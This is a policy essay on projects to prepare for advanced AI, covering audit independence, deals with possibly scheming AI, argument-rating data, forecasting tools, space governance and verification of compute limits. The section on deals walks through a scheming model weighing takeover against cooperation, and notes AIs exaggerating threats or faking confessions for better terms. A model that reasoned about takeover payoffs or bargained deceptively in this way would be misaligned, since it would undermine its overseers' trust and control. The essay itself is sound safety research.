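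Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's separate operating rules leave large loopholes. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A new organisation could close both gaps itself with waiting periods and full disclosure by funders, but it would still need developers to invite it back unless a regulator assigned the auditors.

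Forethought thinks that staff with experience in American national security would be particularly valuable, because they could speak credibly about sabotage by foreign states. But a group of such staff would be poorly placed to reassure other countries, or to check whether a model is loyal to someone in the American government. Two organisations in different countries that could both examine the same model would be more convincing than one.

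### Deals with possibly misaligned AI

If audits fail, people may have to rely on the AI to reveal its own misalignment. The broker that Forethought proposes would reward the AI for doing so and for helping with safety research.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates the idea with a scenario set in March 2028. A company has fully automated software engineering with a model called CoCo-Q, and the more capable CoCo-R is on its way. The safety team can't tell whether CoCo-Q is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). If it is, it has little chance of taking over, but it might be able to help people stop a successor that could take over.

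The AI would compare what it expects from a deal with what it expects from an attempted takeover. Let q be its trust in the promise, meaning the probability it gives to people keeping their word, and let V be the value of the reward. If it gets nothing when people break the promise, the deal is worth q × V. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, W the value of success and F the payoff after a failure. The attempt is then worth p × W + (1 − p) × F. The AI should accept if

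q × V > p × W + (1 − p) × F

With q at 0.5, p at 0.05, W at 1 and F at 0, this becomes 0.5 × V > 0.05, so the offer has to be worth more than 0.1, or a tenth of what a successful takeover would be worth to the AI. Other assumptions lead to very different minimum offers.

| Trust in the promise | Chance of takeover | Payoff after failure | Offer must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
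| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.176 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row matches an example in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, where a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of the universe's resources. If the AI were instead risk-averse and valued a share x of the universe at √x, the original example would require 0.5 × √x > 0.05, so any share above 1 percent would be enough. This is a reason to try to make AI systems risk-averse, in case other attempts to align them fail.

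The fifth row has the uncomfortable implication that an AI has less to lose by attempting a takeover if people would treat it well after a failed one. A developer that cares about AI welfare would therefore have to offer more in a deal, or make the reward for cooperation clearly better than the treatment after a failure.

An AI that is too weak to take over may still need a large offer to disclose its goals, because it can instead keep quiet and hope that its successor shares them. Suppose the successor has a 30 percent chance of taking over, and the present AI would value that outcome at half as much as its own takeover. Silence is then worth 0.15 of the value of its own takeover. If disclosure would remove the successor's chance entirely, an AI with 0.5 trust that the offer will be honoured would need an offer worth more than 0.3 on the same scale. The offer needed is therefore smallest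 for an AI that is weak and also doubts that its successor would share its goals.

Credibility is the hard part because a bigger offer can't fully make up for low trust. In the original example, once trust falls to 0.05, the AI would turn down even an offer of everything. A very large promise may also be harder to believe than a modest one. *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as the fundamental challenge.

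It is unusually hard for an AI to check whether a promise is real. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. A model offered $10 million for a confession can't check with a bank, and it has good reason to suspect a test, since developers routinely test models with invented scenarios. It probably can't sue if nobody pays. By the time payment is due, the company may have new managers and may have retrained the model or stopped running it.

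Forethought's proposed broker would try to build trust before a large deal was needed. It would adopt a policy of never lying to AIs, make small deals, keep them and publish the record. It would hold the money in escrow so that the company could not change its mind. Its lawyers would work out how far current law could make such a deal binding. Someone would also need the legal power to act if the broker's trustees misused the money. A public record might reach later models through their training data, although their developers would control that data.

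*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about credibility and suggests deals that people can verifiably complete soon. For example, a broker could donate to a cause the model chose before asking for the last part of its help. The model then wouldn't have to rely on a government or company to keep a promise for decades, but it would still have to believe the evidence that the donation went through.

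Much of the published work on deals consists of proposals, so there is little evidence about how a real schemer would respond. Forethought suggests that researchers train models to hide a goal, then test whether promises of a reward lead them to disclose it. A positive result would show that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but a model trained to scheme may differ greatly from one that became a schemer by accident.

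Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises two basic doubts. Nobody knows whether models can want anything, and it is unclear whether the other party to a deal is one conversation, every running copy or the model's weights. Some researchers answer that a payment only needs to change the model's behaviour, whether or not the model wants anything. That may settle the first doubt, but a contract still has to specify who receives the payment.

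A reader of Redwood Research's proposal pointed out that an AI could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. It could also confess to misalignment that doesn't exist. A broker should therefore pay for evidence that people can check, such as a demonstration of an ability the model had concealed, rather than for confessions. On present evidence, an honesty policy and a few small deals seem worth trying because they cost little, but promising an AI a noticeable share of the future doesn't seem worth trying.

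### Data for judging arguments

AI systems have improved fastest at tasks where software can check the answer. Software can rarely check answers to questions about strategy and philosophy, so developers find it harder to train models on them or measure progress. Forethought thinks early preparation could make good AI help with these questions available three to six months sooner.

The best existing start is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Experts judged, for example, whether a particular criticism of a particular argument for utilitarianism succeeds, rather than whether utilitarianism is true. They rated each criticism for strength, correctness, clarity, how central its target is to the position, and overall quality.

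One position is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another criticism is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because "all her beliefs are true" includes her moral beliefs. The human raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

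Cooper and colleagues score a model as a judge by checking how it ranks pairs of criticisms of the same position. A model that ranks a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores. For example, if people gave the two criticisms 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. A model that rates the two equally gets half the penalty. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173, Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, and GPT-5, the best model tested, had 0.080.

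Experts agreed with one another more than with GPT-5. On a different measure, which covers several of the ratings, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average and GPT-5's by 0.208. In a further trial, several raters scored 52 criticisms separately and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. This supports the claim that people can agree about the quality of an argument without agreeing on its conclusion. But the raters were a small group who worked together, and people from other philosophical traditions might have agreed less.

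Letting models reason for longer made little difference. The average penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. Newer models may do better, although METR found in November 2026 that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

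A model could also score well on this dataset by recognising writing style, which a successor should fix. Models wrote many of the bad criticisms, while the team's long criticisms are almost always strong. The organisers could rewrite every criticism in the same style before testing and see how much the scores fall.

Forethought estimates that useful training would take dozens of times more human ratings than the present 1,458. Thirty times as many would be about 44,000. At ten minutes each, these would take roughly 7,300 hours, or about $440,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Writing the arguments and discussing disagreements would add to the cost, but people with good judgement are probably harder to find than the money. Forethought suggests recruiting graduate students in fields such as philosophy, and writing tests that distinguish good reasoning from flattery and from avoidance of taboo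 conclusions.

Besides the ratings, Forethought wants someone to work out how to increase research on large strategic questions a hundredfold, reserve access to computing power and future models, and prepare to spend well over $100 million on running those models. A small team could postpone most of this work until its ratings had shown some benefit.

A model might learn merely to please its raters. If they all came from one intellectual circle, it could become very good at producing arguments that circle already finds persuasive. The organisers should therefore recruit raters who disagree on the conclusions, publish the ratings on which they still differ, and keep some subjects out of the training data. If the trained model improves only on the subjects it was trained on, it has probably learned the raters' tastes.

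### Track records, forecasts and assistants

AI can also make it easier to deceive the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that governments and others spend perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda. AI could let anyone produce fluent arguments for a false claim, and people might respond by distrusting every argument, including good ones.

Forethought proposes tools that make honesty pay. One would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare each with what happened. A founder could start with the predictions of well-known commentators. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

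(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a commentator is 90 percent sure of each of ten predictions, and seven come true. Seven errors of 0.01 and three of 0.81 average 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering "50 percent" every time. If the commentator had been 70 percent sure, the score would have been 0.21. The measure therefore penalises false confidence, which audiences often reward.

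Most commentators don't state probabilities, so the founder would have to translate phrases such as "very likely" into numbers, and the commentators would dispute the translation. They could also avoid being scored by making vaguer predictions. The founder could reduce these problems by reporting how many of each person's statements were too vague to score, and by asking commentators to approve the interpretation before anyone knows the outcome.

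The existing evidence concerns readers more than public figures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits X's Community Notes with doing better than earlier fact-checking on social media, largely because they quickly attach written context to viral claims. It also cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the facts explain most of this effect, rather than any special persuasive skill. These results are encouraging, but Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from public figures becoming more careful once they know that others will check them, which remains untested. The people most in need of correction may also distrust whoever does the scoring.

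Forethought also suggests a public platform where anyone could ask good forecasting models about important questions. In early 2025, expert human forecasters still beat the best models, so the platform should publish its own track record. Testing it on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but the test is only valid if the model had no access to the results. One reader of the list, who is building tools for public reasoning, argues that AI systems are as promising for using forecasts as for making them. For instance, an AI that plans a company's purchases could consult hundreds of forecasts that no manager has time to read.

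The same techniques could help investigators analyse public information. Forethought advises choosing subjects such as compliance with treaties or broken corporate promises, and avoiding work that would reveal military weaknesses. A founder could sell investors ratings of companies' statements. But a business whose customers pay for exclusive information has a reason to keep its best findings from the public.

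Forethought expects AI assistants that manage much of a person's life to spread within a year or two, and wants to see one that helps people act on their considered preferences instead of their impulses. For example, it could delay an angry email until the morning. Many users would welcome this, but a company that nudges millions of people towards its own idea of good judgement has considerable power. Users should be able to see each nudge and switch it off.

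A start-up would also struggle to compete with developers that already have the users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expresses the hope that people will choose honest and reliable models in an open market. But OpenAI's account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic shows that a major developer can still release a flattering model. A founder may have more effect by publishing tests of assistants' advice than by building another assistant.

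Governments could use such tests when they buy AI. Chan describes an American executive order that requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and open about ideological judgements. Guidance for the order gives examples of evidence agencies can request from suppliers.

A founder who wants to widen civil servants' access to strong AI could spend the first year helping one department clear the security and legal checks for a leading model, train staff to use it on a few routine tasks, and compare their work with that of colleagues who don't have it. The team could also ask the model the same policy question twice, once under the name of an official who supports the policy and once under the name of one who opposes it. If the advice changes to suit the official, the department should fix this before ministers rely on the advice. Staff may stop checking the model's answers, so the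 comparison should include some tasks on which the model is known to make mistakes.

### A space governance institute

The project Forethought is least confident about is a think tank that would study how AI and space policy affect each other. It would be modelled on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which studies how new technologies affect national security.

The most immediate reason to found the organisation is that companies may put data centres in orbit, where they might escape their home country's AI rules. The larger reason is that whoever first builds self-replicating industry beyond Earth might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else without attacking anyone. If such an industry doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times as much industry for as long as both kept doubling. The lead would matter less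 if raw materials ran short or the rival found a faster method.

Almost all the resources that people could ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first settlers to claim them might be hard to dislodge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders may have the advantage over interstellar distances.

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests promoting an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty under which simply seizing resources is clearly illegal. Forethought's more ambitious ideas include:

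- export controls on technology for self-replicating industry
- a close review of the cargo on every launch beyond Earth orbit
- equal shares of the solar system's resources for everyone alive today, with some held back for future generations
- a ban on interstellar travel until people can govern it well, or until a fixed date such as 2100

Forethought has already begun some of the research. In March, it was running a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars and hoped to become more certain about the questions that the case for an institute depends on. It estimates that the space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small independent group could be noticed. But companies would have a strong incentive to spend more if that group threatened something valuable.

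If space matters only late in an intelligence explosion, as Forethought suspects it may, much better AI advice will be available by then. Detailed rules for sharing out distant stars can almost certainly wait. Rules for orbital data centres may be needed sooner, and so may work on the treaty if companies start to claim resources on the Moon and other governments accept those claims. One or two specialists at an existing think tank could follow both issues for far less than a new institute would cost. They could agree in advance to seek money for an institute if a developer announced plans to train a leading model in orbit, or if a government recognised a claim that excluded other countries.

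## Preparing to agree on limits and to verify them

The two remaining projects on Forethought's list, AI tools for coordination and a coalition of scientists, could help rivals slow AI development together. Rivals who want that option have to prepare early, because no government will keep to a limit for long if it can't tell whether the others are doing the same, and some ways to check take years to build.

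### The terms of a limit

An agreement has to define what it limits. Computation is the easiest thing to count, so a treaty could ban training runs above a stated number of operations. But that number goes out of date as methods improve. The Decoder reports that, for this reason, Anthropic's proposed rules for frontier AI, which Amodei released with an essay in June, would start with computation and eventually switch to capability. Capability is closer to the danger, but testers can measure it only once a model exists, and the model may hide what it can do. A treaty could sensibly use computation to decide which runs inspectors watch and then stop runs based on capability.

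The parties also need a way to check compliance without exposing trade or military secrets, and an agreed response to cheating. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors find out, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × L

If inspectors catch 40 percent of cheats, the penalty has to be more than 1.5 times the gain to deter cheating. Trade sanctions may not deter a state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. The other parties' best response would then be to resume their own work, which helps only if they discover the cheating before the cheater's lead is too large. For the most serious violations, early detection probably matters more than the size of the penalty.

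Finally, the agreement needs a condition for ending the limit, or sceptics will reasonably suspect that a supposedly temporary limit is permanent. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety. It didn't name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met. A treaty would have to name a judge, or set a date on which the limit lapses unless the parties renew it.

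*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails pauses the relevant work. Other developers are told of the result and pause similar work. The developers study the danger and add safeguards, then resume once they meet a safety threshold. The scheme could be voluntary, set by contract, run by a shared auditor or required by law. The voluntary version depends on companies telling their competitors when their own models fail. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, so governments would have to tell them in advance what they may agree on.

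### Why large training runs are visible

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates. It has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and in practice it gets 40 percent of that speed. The run takes

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts for almost five months, about as much power as 115,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, the grid operator knows the load, and the chipmaker knows who bought the chips. Hiding all of this from a foreign intelligence service would be very difficult.

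The argument gets weaker when the run is smaller, spread out or only a later stage of training. The table varies one factor at a time.

| Case | Chips per site | Duration | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large run | 100,000 | 145 days | 140 MW |
| Same result after three years of better methods | 3,700 | 145 days | 5 MW |
| Spread over 50 sites, with a fifth of the speed lost | 2,000 | 181 days | 2.8 MW |
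| Later-stage training with a tenth of the computation | 10,000 | 145 days | 14 MW |

The second row assumes that better methods keep cutting the necessary computation threefold a year, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the recent pace. Over three years, that is a 27-fold cut. A 5-megawatt site looks like an ordinary data centre. Spreading a run over many sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but researchers have found ways for them to do so much less often.

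Later-stage training may be the hardest to detect. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to running the model on tasks, which looks like serving customers. An inspector who measured only power use might not notice that a company had switched from serving customers to training its model. A ban on large training runs could therefore delay the next big model while existing models kept improving.

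All four cases still require thousands of specialised chips, so it is better to monitor the total stock of chips than the single giant run.

### Five ways to check

A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory until its destruction. Few companies can make such chips, and inspectors need to look at only a sample. If a country has secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, a check of 300 chosen at random finds at least one missing with probability

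1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Manufacturers already keep sales records, so governments could start a register of new chips fairly soon. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and some buyers evade controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government is investigating a chip-industry executive for possible smuggling, and that China is developing competing chips. An American register would miss those Chinese chips unless China took part. A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies have been able to rent AI chips abroad without importing them, and in November the United States restricted this remote access. A useful register would therefore cover large renters of chips as well as owners.

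Data-centre inspection starts from outside, with satellite images and electricity records, and continues on site, where inspectors count chips and trace the cables that join them. If inspectors visit a random tenth of declared sites every month, they have a 41 percent chance of visiting a particular site at least once in five months. If a cheat spreads a prohibited run over ten of those sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them rises to 99.5 percent. Spreading the run makes each site less conspicuous, but it gives inspectors more chances to catch it, provided they would recognise the work when they saw it. Governments can already monitor from outside, but visits need a treaty, and inspectors can't visit an undeclared data centre unless intelligence agencies find it first.

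Records of training runs could show what the chips were doing. In a method the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. Inspectors then choose a few segments of the run, repeat them on a trusted machine and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, inspectors who repeat 20 segments chosen at random will detect the falsification with probability 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, and the check takes 2 percent as much computation as the run.

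Chips give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow some difference, which a careful cheat could exploit. A secret run also leaves no records to check, though inspectors can partly solve this by comparing the records they do have with the register and asking what every chip was doing in every hour. Checking runs by repeating calculations is still mainly a research method, and reinforcement learning is harder to repeat exactly than ordinary training.

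With tamper-resistant hardware, the chip itself would enforce the limit. A chip could be designed to work in a large cluster only with a licence, or to prove roughly where it is. If a known station sends the chip a signal and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Current chips have some of the parts, such as protected keys and encrypted memory, but they weren't designed to withstand a state that owns the chip and can spend months taking it apart. Designing better chips and replacing existing ones would take years.

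Such chips also create a political problem. If one country makes the chips, others will suspect that it can switch them off or spy through them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A design that both sides could inspect, and that required keys from both to change a limit, would address part of this concern.

The last method uses AI systems as confidential inspectors. Forethought suggests that AI could act as a trusted intermediary in arms control or the licensing of trade secrets, where the parties need to verify claims but can't accept full disclosure. For example, two states might agree on a model and a question, run the model on a sealed machine with access to one side's code and records, release only a yes-or-no answer, and then erase everything. A hundred such answers reveal at most 100 bits, a tiny fraction of what the model has read.

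Forethought thinks that many coordination tools could use existing AI, but rival states would demand much more from an AI inspector than companies demand from an assistant. The inspector could be secretly loyal to whoever trained it, and the side being inspected could plant text in its own records to mislead it. Both sides should therefore try to fool the inspector with invented records before either relies on it. Coordination tools also include AI that helps negotiators find compromises, which Forethought considers most promising when there are too many possible deals to search by hand. A faulty suggestion would do less harm than a faulty inspection would, because people still have to accept the deal.

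### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project. Its Plan A is a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, and that it calls the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. ITmedia summarizes the main steps in Japanese.

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
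|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China halt the development of new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances in stages but stays at or below the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays while researchers learn to train honest AI and verify that it is safe |
| From 2040 | The limits loosen once safety is confirmed, and superintelligence follows |

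Plan A therefore limits how capable AI becomes much more than how widely people use it. In the scenario, AI does about 85 percent of work by 2035, and the economy roughly doubles each year. The US government pays each citizen a dividend of about $1 million a year, funded by charges on AI and robots. The consortium spreads computing and robot production among other countries so that no state or company has a monopoly.

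The plan makes all AI research fully transparent. This makes cheating easier to notice and reduces the need for confidential inspectors, but a secret project could copy whatever the others publish. Such a project might still pose little danger. If legal projects ran ten million chips, 100,000 hidden ones would be about 1% of the total. The same chips would be far more dangerous if the agreement had shut down everyone else's.

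By 2029, governments could set up a register and outside monitoring, but they probably couldn't replace the world's chips with tamper-resistant ones. An early halt would therefore have to rely on inspections and intelligence. Companies could also disguise later-stage training as permitted use of existing models, which would leave a serious gap in the halt from the start.

One reader praises the scenario's detail but doubts that its politics are plausible. Leaders would have to accept by 2028 that AI policy and rivalry with China are the same problem, and the reader thinks few politicians see them that way. The reader also asks why a government that feared the AI companies enough to halt them wouldn't take them over. A takeover would make a deal with China easier to enforce, but it would give one government control of the most capable AI.

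### Calls from inside the companies

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

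The letter asks for less than some headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories want the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can all sign that, which helps explain the broad support. For the same reason, the signatures don't show how many signatories would support an actual pause.

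The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic cited much the same collective action problem when it dropped its pledge to pause. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Verification would let a company make its own restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, which a private promise can't do.

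Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed with the general aim, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take alone. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and require the verification methods that the employees called for in their letter.

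Forethought's coalition would let employees act without waiting for their managers. Members would agree on minimal red lines, for example that an AI must refuse to help with a blatant seizure of power and that outsiders must be able to verify this. If a company or government project crossed one of these lines, the coalition would recommend that members refuse to work there. It would also advise whistleblowers and handle confidential information. Forethought suggests that members make individual pledges, which could avoid antitrust trouble. It also suggests a founder who has worked in machine learning, perhaps with an experienced campaigner.

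More than a thousand employees were willing to sign the public letter, but giving up a job is a much greater sacrifice. An organiser could lower the risk with conditional pledges, in which members promise to act only if, say, 300 colleagues at the same company have promised too. The coalition also needs to name someone to judge whether a red line has been crossed, or members will argue about it until it is too late to act. Forethought warns that such a coalition could backfire or lose its purpose by taking on other causes. A boycott could also leave a company with only the people who care least about safety. The threat of a boycott probably works best if members rarely have to carry it out, and they have to make it before AI can replace them.

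### The American–Chinese channel

The United States and China have begun with steps much smaller than a limit. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At the summit that followed, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November.

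A channel needs staff and rules before it is useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's criterion might exclude near misses that Triolo's would cover.

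*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 based partly on conversations with people close to the talks, gives a fuller agenda. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. These definitions would help prepare for a limit, because a treaty needs the same ones.

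Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a "major" military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

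The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, Abiri (2026) was still proposing topics for it in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, mainly what developers must do before they release a system. There is no confirmation that the session took place.

Expectations are low. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both may be right about a treaty, but inspectors and engineers from the two countries could still test a register or an AI inspector on invented data without either government promising to slow down.

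### The case against a brake

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths, or 3.75 percent of a world population of eight billion. On this crude count, which ignores future generations, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points. ITmedia reports that AI Futures puts that risk at 10 to 30 percent, so Plan A could easily meet this threshold by the group's own figures. For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, even a delay that removed it completely would not be worthwhile. Plan A's supporters can reply that expert-level AI would save many of those lives during the delay. That would lower the threshold but wouldn't settle the dispute over the risk.

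Opponents also fear that a limit would help rivals. McGuire says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader that stops while its rival continues in secret could lose its whole advantage. To prevent this, a limit should bind each side only while inspectors can confirm that the other is complying, as the veil-of-ignorance bargain would also require. Until such verification exists, the risk of helping rivals is a strong objection to any long American pause.

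A body that could locate and switch off every advanced chip would have enormous power, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor object to limits. AI Futures replies that an unrestrained race also concentrates power in whoever wins. Both dangers are real, so the design of the limit matters. The system would be harder to take over if several countries held the keys, inspection results were published and computing was widely spread, but these measures would also slow a justified shutdown.

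Others think no brake is necessary. Before the September summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but not that it would do so if it might lose the lead.

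Each man faces disagreement on his own side. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave their default path. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

An administration that rejects an AI slowdown could still want some of the tools that a slowdown would use. A chip register would help it enforce the export controls it tightened in November, and a staffed incident channel would help it find out whether a Chinese AI agent had attacked an American hospital by accident. These tools are the easiest to start on now because nobody has to agree on a slowdown first.

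## What earlier preparedness efforts achieved

Governments have prepared for rare disasters for decades, and some of those disasters happened. The table lists the main cases and the best evidence about each.

| Case | What people prepared | What came | What the preparation changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pandemic planning | An influenza strategy and many exercises | Covid-19 | Little at first, though officials reused a draft law | Public inquiry |
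| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | A US influenza exercise | Covid-19, five months later | Very little | Official report, press |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Draft plans for a flooded New Orleans | Hurricane Katrina, 13 months later | Probably better evacuation and rescue | Congressional investigations |
| US Target Capabilities List | Capabilities drawn mainly from terrorism scenarios | Hurricanes and a pandemic | Unknown | Government audits |
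| Year 2000 repairs | Corrected software | Few serious failures | Disputed | Comparisons between countries |
| US bank stress tests, 2009 | About $75 billion in extra capital | A recession close to the one tested | Probably restored confidence in banks | Capital raised, market prices |
| Dutch flood planning | Wider rivers, stronger dikes, regular revision | River floods in July 2021 | Probably less damage | Comparison with neighbours |

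### Britain's influenza plan

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the world's best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain was ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, a 2011 plan for influenza, paid too little attention to preventing the spread of a disease, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Mengesha and colleagues add that British planners had not anticipated transmission by people without symptoms.

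In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with up to 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but did not complete the briefing paper or the quarantine plan.

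Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report said that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. When Prime Minister Theresa May and other ministers met four months later to discuss pandemic influenza, nobody mentioned that conclusion.

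The ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. They had also agreed to plan for several kinds of pandemic and to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, but the board's work plan included neither. Its deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

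Officials drew on a draft pandemic bill from the board's plan when they wrote the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Hallett also counts the system for treating small outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola as a success. But no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association didn't learn about Alice until 2022.

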